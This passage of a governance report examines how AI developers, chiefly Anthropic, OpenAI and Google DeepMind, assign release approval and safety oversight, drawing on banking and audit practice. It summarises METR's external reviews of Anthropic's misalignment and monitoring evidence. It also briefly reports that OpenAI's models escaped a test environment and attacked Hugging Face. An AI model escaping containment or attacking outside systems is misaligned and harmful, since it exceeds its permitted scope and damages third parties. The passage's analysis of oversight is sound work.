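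Decisions that hurt the company commercially are better evidence than explanations. The pause in releasing new advanced models that Amodei announced on 30 November was one such decision, because it delayed products that customers would have paid for. Outsiders can't tell whether Kaplan proposed, supported or opposed the pause. It also came from the chief executive, who could have ordered it no matter who was RSO.

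### A judgement that outsiders could check

The policy has a threshold for automated research, the point at which AI systems speed up AI development so much that other dangers could arrive very quickly. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the previous rate and AI could plausibly account for much of the increase.

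Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February, and the July change can affect whether the threshold is met. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI helped was 10 points a year on some scale, and progress would by now have slowed to 4 points without AI tools but is still 10 with them. AI would have made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic still wouldn't have met the threshold under the July wording, which would require 20 points.

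Anthropic reasoned that the trend may continue if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up. This is reasonable, and the company admits that the threshold has been hard to define. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the threshold, so Kaplan presumably helped decide when his own field of research would count as dangerous.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows Anthropic's statements to investors in the autumn, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Yet in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had concluded, with some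 uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. The policy requires external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If the company has crossed it because of models that don't exist yet, it is unclear whether any current model counts. The RSO is responsible for interpreting the policy, but the LTBT could avoid the argument by requesting a review anyway.

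METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has examined two parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In October it reviewed the part about misalignment, the possibility that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that part on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can hardly count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

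METR thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

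This is close to the best case for external review. METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning, and an executive who wanted to proceed would have had little reason to separate the two. The distinction also matters for the next decision, because if the risk is low due to the models' limited abilities, the same reasoning will fail when the models improve, even if nobody at Anthropic becomes less careful.

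The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but cited its expectations for future models as the reason, so the review may not have changed Anthropic's view.

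The public can check METR's work only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) accompanied the review. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for the assessment but kept the right to remove confidential material. To avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

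The confidentiality is understandable, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research might help rivals do the same. But that account would also let outsiders judge whether the RSO had interpreted the threshold fairly. METR's second review also appeared 113 days after the date that the Risk Report covered. That delay would be tolerable for a bank's loan book, but Anthropic released a newer model within the same week.

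### The founders after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics expect the listing to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. The listing makes the financial cost of every delay visible, because investors can now sell within minutes of hearing about one.

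The founders have some protection from those investors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Kaplan and McCandlish are among the seven.

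Their control has several limits:

- The founders' share does not elect the directors chosen by the LTBT, who make up a majority of the board.
- If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same way as those of the public shareholders.
- The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.
- It gives its owners no right to profits.

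The last three come from *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which also reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares as an ordinary investor. Since a separate block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, each founder owns roughly 1.4%, and the seven together own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 0.3% of the company each. As in the earlier shareholding example, a smaller stake would make an expensive delay easier to accept without changing the owner's threshold for wanting one.

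The founders' 50.1% voting share probably affects the RSO less than it seems to, mainly by making his job more secure. Stockholders don't vote on whether to release a model, and the founders can't use their votes to overrule the RSO's decision or a board that refuses to approve a Risk Report. But outside investors who are angry about a delayed model can't vote the founders out, so Kaplan has less reason than a hired officer to fear dismissal for caution. The same security protects an RSO who approves too much, and in that case only the LTBT's directors would have a realistic chance of replacing him.

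The security of the LTBT depends partly on the employees, who will receive a class of stock that votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes these as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the LTBT. Requiring the employees' support is a real restriction, since some of them joined because of the company's safety promises, but they also own shares and work for the founders.

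The company's legal form may help a cautious RSO. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Directors could cite this duty to justify a costly delay, but it does not require them to support one, since they could also cite the stockholders' interests in opposing it.

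### Objections to the company and to the post

Much of the criticism of Anthropic would apply no matter who was RSO. On the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, joined a public statement against the company. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the charge that Anthropic warns of AI systems that improve themselves and escape human control, yet races to build them first. Appointing a separate RSO would not answer this charge, because an independent officer who faithfully applied the current policy would make Anthropic more careful but would still be helping it race.

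Amodei's reply also concerns the company's strategy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of AI developers, so how they build AI matters as well as whether they do. When many organisations can build powerful systems, each one's choice of safeguards can make a large difference. Critics can accept this and still doubt that Anthropic has to be at the front.

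Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises AI companies, concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would take no step to slow down alone, except letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The pause a month later partly counters his conclusion, though it covered only the release of new models, not the research behind them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits the company with taking bold stands, sometimes at substantial cost, and calls its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

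The objections to the post are narrower. An RSO who is also chief science officer reviews research they help direct, interprets the rules that limit it and owns shares that may gain value from it. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a direct defence of giving both jobs to one person, but its policy contains an indirect one, since the chief executive must also approve Risk Reports, hundreds of employees can read them and outsiders can criticise them. Anthropic also gave the LTBT power over the choice of reviewers, which suggests that it wanted the RSO to be accountable.

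This defence works fairly well against an RSO who hides evidence, because so many people would notice something missing. It is weaker against one who sees all the evidence but judges it too leniently, since most of those people can only comment. The board and the LTBT can do more, but they need to know enough to disagree with a leading AI scientist. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Its four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist.

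Anthropic lists AI safety expertise among the qualities it wants in trustees, and one of the five seats is empty. The existing trustees also have relevant experience. Ben Bernanke, for example, led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 crisis and has seen what happens when institutions trust their own risk models too much. The trustees can get technical knowledge by requesting a review like METR's, but they would have to request it before Anthropic released the model and wait for the answer.

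Even someone who entirely rejects the Center for AI Safety's criticism has a reason to care who the RSO is. Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers holding it back, by choice or because they have to, when there are signs of trouble. Under Anthropic's present arrangement, one of the two people who must decide that something looks wrong probably also helped plan the model.

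## Founders and executives in safety roles at other AI companies

Anthropic has a named post whose holder approves its models. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, approval passes through several groups of executives and directors, and Microsoft, Meta and xAI don't seem to have a dedicated risk executive. An assessor would find few dual-hatted officers at these companies, but would still need to know who can refuse a release that the business wants.

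### OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. OpenAI (2025), an update on the company's voluntary commitments, describes the committee's job as overseeing major model releases. The first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, some other directors, and executives such as the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One of their early tasks was a 90-day review of the company's safety practices. Altman therefore sat on a committee that oversaw his own work as chief executive.

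Altman left the committee that September, and OpenAI declined to comment on why. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee had been set up to make recommendations and would now become an independent oversight committee of the board. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 the committee had four members and could halt a release it considered unsafe. Kolter said its work also covers less dramatic dangers, such as a badly designed chatbot that harms people's mental health.

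Kolter's position became more important in the autumn of 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and came to terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows the restructuring, safety and security decisions must consider only OpenAI's mission. The group says the nonprofit oversees the company through the committee, which can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release.

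The committee could already stop a release, so the agreements may have added little to its powers. Their main value is probably that OpenAI can no longer take those powers away without giving two states grounds to object. The rule about the mission is harder to enforce, because directors can leave profit out of their stated reasons and still let it influence them. The auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiments similarly favoured the imaginary client who had hired them.

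The committee seems to use its authority. In the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee had often asked for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain calls this limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job, which seems about right. No similar request by Anthropic's board or trust is publicly known. But Kolter's testimony doesn't show whether OpenAI's managers would have delayed those models anyway.

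Outside directors may also know too little to contradict a company's scientists. OpenAI partly addressed this in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the committee. Christiano came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and will also attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Even an expert director depends on employees to report problems. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the committee that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in an investigation of a serious incident. This is one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals. But if the researchers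 are right about the effect on their colleagues, the committee could hear about fewer problems even if it keeps all its formal powers.

### Who decides before the committee steps in

Executives make the decisions about safeguards that the committee oversees. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards that a model needs, and "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects the recommendation. When OpenAI updated the framework, it explained that the group can make recommendations such as approval, further tests or stronger protections.

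Suppose the advisory group wants three more weeks of tests because a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The group can only recommend the delay. If the leadership rejects the advice, the release goes ahead unless the committee learns of the disagreement in time and intervenes. "Leadership" presumably means Altman or someone he chooses, so he probably kept the power to decide on releases even though he gave up his part in the review when he left the committee.

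OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework refers readers to the older policy for details of who approves a deployment. It adds one overseer, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for systemic risk for EU purposes. That board might be able to keep a model off the European market, but a subsidiary's directors seldom have much power over the parent company.

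Under the governance framework, the advisory group, the head of preparedness, the chief compliance officer and several others may propose changes to the framework itself, and OpenAI's lawyers run the process. Material changes go to the board committee "for oversight", whereas Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

OpenAI's clearest case of dual-hatting is now Mia Glaese, who ranks below the chief executive. In July 2026 the company merged its safety and research teams, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* reports that the safety teams now answer to Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment. Her new title is vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke, at first as interim head, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded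 safety into research again*.

How serious this conflict is depends on what research Glaese directs. If it is mostly alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend, she reviews few commercial decisions of her own. If her teams also build the models that OpenAI sells, she has a self-review conflict with every release. If, in that case, she is also the executive who monitors systemic risk, OpenAI could lose its presumption of compliance with the EU's code of practice. The company could avoid this by assigning the monitoring to someone else, such as the chief compliance officer.

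It is less clear who leads preparedness, the work of assessing catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Neither account includes a separate head of preparedness, and Jain is the nearest equivalent.

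The previous head, Dylan Scandinaro, held the job for about five months before moving to research on AI systems that improve themselves. Directors of Naval Reactors, by contrast, served eight years.

Dividing the work has advantages. As TNW points out, managers can easily ignore a central team's warnings, and specialists who work next to the engineers may be more useful. But a model that falls just below the limits for both hacking and self-improvement might be more dangerous than either result suggests, because it has both abilities. Someone has to notice such combined risks, and the only person OpenAI has named with a view of all three areas reports to an executive who also runs research.

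OpenAI has still shown restraint under this arrangement. In early August, weeks after its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached the critical threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. At that threshold, the framework requires safeguards during development, before any release. OpenAI has not revealed who made the decision, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how Jain, Glaese or Altman would handle a conflict.

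### Google DeepMind's forums and councils

Several bodies at Google DeepMind have a role in safety. The Launch Review forum approves models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), and is the only one that clearly does so. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A Responsibility and Safety Council monitors emerging risks and reviews safety assessments, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

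Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows some low-risk releases, for example to a few trusted testers, without the usual assessment of dangerous abilities if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk. Outsiders cannot tell from this who makes the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, criticises the framework's new governance section as thin because it leaves out who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

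This gap matters most for judgements that a developer can easily skew in its own favour. Under the framework, Google may consider other companies' models when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to rely heavily on this marginal-risk argument in a Risk Report. Google has not named anyone outside the business who would have to approve its use of the argument.

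In August 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stopped running the company and became its chair, in a restructuring that followed delays to its models and a series of departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu's duties include developing Gemini, Google's main family of models, along with frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers (9to5Google, 2026).

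Kavukcuoglu therefore has both research and product goals. A source told Axios that he had already been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Google doesn't seem to publish the forum's membership, but if he or his subordinates control the forum, the people who built a model also approve it.

The change took day-to-day control away from a founder, but this may not make the unit more cautious. Axios reports that many people saw Hassabis as a good steward of increasingly powerful AI. As a Nobel laureate and co-founder of the laboratory, he could probably resist pressure from Google more easily than most executives. He may still have influence as chair, but it is unclear whether he can stop a release.

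In late August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team had tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, among other things.

After this change, the testers no longer work for the executive whose models they test, which improves separation on paper. But some testers feared losing access to the developers' work and with it the ability to ask the right questions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would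 strengthen their contribution to safety.

The team now belongs to the division run by Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, who is responsible for Google's relations with governments. A finding that a model could help someone make a weapon might strengthen the case for a law that his lobbyists oppose. The move may have replaced a conflict of interest over research with one over lobbying, and may have made it harder for the team to learn what the researchers are doing.

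### Whether a council dilutes the conflict

A council can catch more mistakes than one executive if its members have different information. Suppose five executives sit on a launch forum and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw. The chance that at least one notices it is about 83%. But if all five rely on the same summary from the team that built the model, and the summary omits the flaw, they are hardly more likely to notice it than one executive would be.

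Noticing a flaw may not be enough to stop a release. If the forum decides by majority, three members would have to object, and the chance that three or more notice the flaw on their own is only about 16%. Usually the one or two who noticed it would have to persuade others, perhaps in front of the executive who sets their budgets.

Adding members does not remove self-interest either. If all five own shares that would rise on a launch, they all share the conflict, and each can feel less responsible for the result. A council dilutes the conflict when some members gain nothing from the release and have the power to delay it. OpenAI's committee comes closer to this than anything Google has described. The directors on Google's AGI Futures Council might have enough distance from a launch, but their role is only advisory.

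### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists safety frameworks from Microsoft, Meta and xAI, but none seems to give an executive risk officer a veto. When SaferAI scored such frameworks in 2025, Microsoft's mentioned a role related to a risk officer's, while Meta's and xAI's apparently mentioned nothing similar.

Even at a company without a risk officer, someone approves every release, presumably one or more executives who also answer for the product's success. They have the same conflict of interest as a chief science officer with a safety title. They may also have no written duty to review the risks, in which case nobody can show that they neglected it.

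A safety officer at Meta or xAI could refuse a release only for as long as the founder accepted the refusal. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and holds a majority of its shareholder votes, and Elon Musk founded xAI and controls it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, is a hired manager whom the board can dismiss, so directors there have more influence if they choose to use it.

European regulators may get clearer answers from Microsoft and xAI, which have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, than from Meta, which has not.

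In the table, the dates are those of the latest framework, announcement or assessment behind each row.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Their other duties | Who can overrule them | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly with the chief executive on Risk Reports | Chief science officer; running the company | The board, and in some cases the Long-Term Benefit Trust | July 2026 |
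| OpenAI | "OpenAI Leadership", presumably the chief executive or a delegate | Running the company | The Safety and Security Committee | May 2026 (framework), September 2026 (committee) |
| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum, membership apparently not public | Unknown for members; the unit's head runs research and the Gemini app | Not stated, presumably Google's chief executive | February 2026 (forum), August 2026 (unit's head) |
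| Microsoft | No dedicated risk officer found; presumably senior executives | Running the business | Presumably the chief executive and the board | 2025 |
| Meta | No dedicated risk officer found; presumably senior executives | Running the business | In practice, the founder | 2025 |
| xAI | No dedicated risk officer found; presumably senior executives | Running the business | In practice, the founder | 2025 |

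## Safeguards for a combined role and when to separate it

A board that gives one person both roles loses some independent challenge, but it can recover part of it if it plans safeguards before the appointment. Internal auditors probably have the most detailed rules for this, written for audit heads who also run another department, such as compliance.

### How auditors handle a second job

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) sets out safeguards for a head of audit who takes on another job. Suppose a bank's head of compliance resigns, and the head of audit runs the compliance department from January to September. The head of audit must first discuss with the board how the extra job could damage the auditors' independence, and suggest safeguards. The board should acknowledge this risk when it approves the job. An independent third party must check the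 compliance department during those months and for 12 months afterwards. The head of audit also needs a plan for handing the department back.

If the extra job is permanent, the audit charter, which sets out the auditors' powers and duties, must describe the job and its safeguards. Someone else, such as an outside firm that reports directly to the board, has to audit compliance for as long as the arrangement lasts. The standards also presume that individual auditors can't be objective about an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months.

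Under these strict rules, an audit head's independence may be impaired if he or she reports to the CFO and audits the treasury, which also reports to the CFO. By that standard, a CFO who is also the CRO and reviews the treasury is clearly not independent.

A 12-month waiting period will often be too short for a risk post. A bad mortgage may take three years to default, so a CRO who used to run lending could finish the waiting period before problems appeared in the loans made under them. Under the standards, the appearance of a conflict can last longer than 12 months. It would make more sense to bar risk officers from reviewing loans or AI models they were responsible for as long as the loans are outstanding or the models are in use.

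Auditors also mostly judge past decisions. If a CFO–CRO breaks a limit in November by buying $500 million of bonds, an outside auditor who discovers the breach in March is too late to stop the purchase. A combined risk role therefore needs some checks before decisions are made.

### Six safeguards

The board should first reassign the few decisions where a comparison of the executive's two jobs has shown the worst conflict. It can move either the business responsibility or the oversight of it. For example, the CFO can keep responsibility for liquidity limits if the treasurer starts reporting to the chief executive. Reassignment is the only safeguard that removes self-review instead of trying to catch its effects. However, the person who takes over may have less expertise, as when the chief executive understands funding less well than the CFO. Reassignment also becomes a formality if the work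 goes to someone who still depends on the executive, such as the CFO's deputy.

A second person should have to sign the important decisions that remain. This restores independent challenge in time to prevent a mistake, provided that the person works outside the business line and sees the calculations as well as the summary. The main drawback is the time it takes. Half a day on each of 60 decisions a year comes to 30 working days, and a signatory who doesn't have 30 days will start signing papers unread. It is better to require signatures on fewer, larger decisions. The board can also test the signatory occasionally with a proposal that contains a deliberate error.

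Risk staff also need a way to reach the board without going through the executive, who may otherwise dismiss a concern before the board hears it. The board can name a deputy, normally the most senior risk specialist, who may bring it any disagreement. This costs little, though the executive may start leaving the deputy out of early discussions. The right to approach the board is of little use if the executive decides the deputy's bonus, so the board should set that bonus. The board should also meet the deputy alone every quarter, even when there is no dispute, because a meeting held only at the deputy's request would look like an accusation. The Institute of Internal Auditors considers quarterly private meetings a leading practice for heads of audit.

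Someone other than the executive should record each serious objection, and the executive's answer, before the decision. The record makes a warning harder to forget and shows later reviewers what the executive knew. Keeping it takes perhaps an hour per decision and may make people less frank, since lawyers could demand the record after an accident. Recording objections has become a formality when most of the answers are just "noted". One remedy is to let the objector approve the wording and add whether the answer was satisfactory.

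People inside a firm can all share the same mistaken belief, as Long-Term Capital Management's partners did, so the board should also commission an outside review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

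The cost depends on what the reviewers examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that audits of the AI models cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways to defeat the models' safeguards. Audits of governance, such as who can approve or override a release, are cheaper and stay valid longer. A governance audit is the natural choice for a combined role, but it won't reveal whether the executive judges the models well.

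The timing of reviews also matters. *Prudential Standard CPS 220 Risk Management* (2019), issued by Australia's bank and insurance regulator, APRA, requires an annual audit of the risk framework and a full independent review at least every three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major AI release roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about ten releases could pass between full reviews. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, a review of a combined role could expire when the executive takes on a new business duty.

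Finally, the arrangement needs an end date, because temporary arrangements tend to last. An end date forces the board to look for a separate risk officer, which costs money and may mean replacing someone who does the job well. To keep renewal from becoming automatic, the risk title can lapse unless the board votes to extend it and gives written reasons. The executive can keep the business job, and so will still be at the company if an old risk decision turns out badly.

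None of these six safeguards changes what the executive stands to gain. A board can stop tying a CFO's bonus to profit, but it can't easily change the incentive a founder has from owning shares.

### Wyelands Bank

Wyelands, a small British bank, had some of these safeguards on paper. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) to Iain Hunter, the bank's former chief executive, explains how they failed. (The Authority, or PRA, supervises British banks.) Hunter was also CRO until July 2017 and kept the CRO's responsibilities until November because nobody else held the post.

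In December 2016, the owner of the GFG Alliance, an international group of businesses, bought the bank. Over the next two years, Wyelands entered into four sets of large and partly complex deals connected with GFG. Two began while Hunter was CRO. One of these was a set of loans to five companies buying generators from a GFG company. The loans totalled well over 25% of the bank's capital, the legal limit for lending to one group of connected borrowers, but the bank had not recognised that the borrowers were connected to GFG.

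In April 2017 the board adopted a policy under which GFG's requests for new business had to go to the board, along with the reasons for the deal. Hunter did not forward most of them. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined him £118,808. It also fined a non-executive director £72,000, partly because he hadn't made sure the bank followed the policy on deals he helped propose, according to the PRA's *PRA takes action against former notified non-executive director of Wyelands Bank Plc*.

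The policy depended on the people it was supposed to restrain. It might have worked better if staff had been unable to send out the money without confirmation from the board's secretary.

Combining the posts was only part of the problem. The other two sets of deals came in late 2018, apparently after a separate CRO had taken over, and one of them exceeded the bank's capital. The PRA found that the risk staff were not independent enough of the business, partly because the bank was small, and that few employees had the expertise for such deals. It also accepted that Hunter had worked with outside advisers to build up the bank's risk management. Wyelands later closed and repaid nearly all its depositors, but by the end of 2022 it had made provisions for all of its remaining £190.9 million loan book.

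### Signs that a combined role is failing

Each sign in the table can have an innocent explanation, so an assessor needs a further check before drawing a conclusion.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The firm changes a threshold shortly before it would apply | The wording was poor, and nobody noticed until a real case came close | Look for earlier complaints about the wording, and count how many past changes made thresholds stricter |
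| Reviews finish after the decision | The decision was urgent, such as a fix for a security flaw | See whether late reviews mostly concern profitable launches, and whether one has ever reversed a decision |
| Nobody has recorded a disagreement over many decisions | Staff settle disputes while drafting | Compare first and final drafts, and interview staff without the executive |
| The board rarely sees cases that it is supposed to see | Few cases qualify | List the cases from payment or release records, and compare the list with the board's minutes |

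A lack of disagreement means little over just a few decisions. If a competent reviewer would object to one proposal in ten, the chance of no objections is about 35% over ten decisions and about 1.5% over 40. Even after 40, the proposals may have been unusually easy, so the drafts are worth reading.

Changed thresholds are harder to interpret. In July, Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research, which made the threshold harder to meet in some circumstances, but in November the company announced that it had met it. This is some evidence that the change was honest, although the announcement was in a share prospectus, where companies have legal reasons to be frank.

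If the further check rules out the innocent explanation, the board should end the combined role earlier than planned. Another safeguard is less likely to help, since the executive has probably learned to work around the existing ones.

### Setting the conditions in advance

Before a board combines the roles, it should decide what conditions would require it to separate them, because an executive who has held both for two years can be hard to replace. The conditions can concern the firm's size, the risk it takes or the strength of the executive's conflict of interest, and meeting any one of them should be enough to require separation. Someone other than the executive should check whether the firm has met them.

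The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Non-systemic UK banks* excuses new banks from some expectations that apply to established banks, but "only for a limited period". Their controls should normally be mature within five years. The PRA has often seen banks outgrow their controls and then spend more on repairing them.

Five years is too long to wait if the business changes sooner. Wyelands began the first of its large deals about five months after its new owner bought it. APRA requires firms to report a material change in their size, business mix or complexity within ten business days of learning of it, and to consider whether their risk framework needs to change too. A board could set itself a similar deadline for reconsidering a combined role.

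### A 60-person bank

Suppose a British bank has 60 staff, £180 million of assets and £18 million of capital. It opened two years ago, takes savings deposits, makes ordinary mortgages and pays no dividends yet. Its CRO has resigned, and the chief executive wants the CFO, who runs the treasury, to take over the role. The head of compliance would normally be a better choice, but has no experience of credit or funding and no spare time.

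The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) sets out the British rules. The chief executive, CFO and chair must be three different people. A small or simple bank may combine the CRO's post with another if, as in the EU, there is no conflict of interest. The PRA can still refuse a combination that the rules allow. Australia's rules are stricter, because APRA explicitly bars the CFO from serving as CRO and also requires the CRO to be independent of the finance department. An Australian bank could only propose an alternative arrangement, which would need APRA's approval.

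The British bank therefore has to remove the conflict before it applies. It could ask an independent director to sign risk decisions, but the PRA doesn't expect such directors to do executive work, and the director would later have to oversee decisions they had signed. A retired CRO on contract would be a better second signatory.

The safeguards use up much of the saving. If the retired CRO works two days a month at £1,200 a day, the annual outside review costs £40,000 and the deputy gets a £15,000 raise, the total is about £84,000 a year. If a full-time CRO would cost £200,000, combining the posts saves only £116,000. If the retired CRO would take the whole job part-time for £84,000, the board should accept that instead. Assuming that nobody suitable will, its written decision could read:

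1. The CFO becomes CRO for 18 months, if the PRA approves. The title then lapses unless the board votes to extend it, which it may do once, for six months.
2. Before the appointment, the treasury moves to the chief executive. An outside accountant prepares the loan-loss provisions and the board's audit committee approves them. The board chooses the stress-test scenarios. The CFO's bonus no longer depends on profit.
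3. The retired CRO must sign every exception to a risk limit. Operations staff will not release money without that signature.
4. The senior risk analyst becomes deputy CRO, meets the board's risk committee alone every quarter and has their pay set by the board. The company secretary records objections and answers.
5. An outside firm reviews the arrangement after 12 months.
6. The bank starts recruiting a separate CRO when its assets reach £210 million. It separates the roles before its assets reach £250 million, before it sells anything other than savings accounts and mortgages, before it lends more than £1.8 million to one group of connected borrowers, or before the CFO regains control of the treasury, whichever comes first.

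The PRA applies lighter accountability rules to banks with assets of up to £250 million. It did not design that threshold for this purpose, but it is a reasonable upper limit for a very small bank. If assets grow by 20% a year, the bank will start recruiting after about ten months and reach £250 million after about 22, so the 18-month limit would normally come first. The £1.8 million limit is 10% of the bank's capital, which is the threshold for a large exposure under British rules. This limit and the one on new products probably matter most, because a bank can agree to an unsuitable deal within hours.

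If the PRA decides that the CFO still has a conflict of interest, perhaps because budgets and profit targets remain part of the job, the bank will have to hire a separate CRO.

### An AI developer with 3,000 staff

The second firm is an AI developer with 3,000 staff and a major release about every 110 days. One of its co-founders runs research, owns many shares and approves releases. The company argues that nobody understands the models better than the co-founder, that they have twice delayed a launch, and that no serious accident has happened.

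A company of this size can afford two people, so the case for combining the roles rests on the co-founder's knowledge and authority. The company can keep the benefit of that knowledge and authority by requiring the co-founder and a separate safety executive to agree before a risky release. The co-founder could then still stop a launch but couldn't approve one alone. This would cause some needless delays. If the safety executive wrongly held up one release in ten for three weeks, the average delay would be about two days per release.

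The Prudential Regulation Authority warns that founders on bank boards can be highly influential and may have reasons to pursue rapid growth and greater risk. The same is surely true of founders at AI companies. Independent directors should therefore appoint the safety executive and have the sole power to dismiss that person.

A company with 3,000 staff probably employs someone who could do the job. But if it applied the auditors' 12-month rule, a scientist promoted from research couldn't judge models they had worked on in the past year, which might include the last three major releases. An outside expert would have to judge those models at first.

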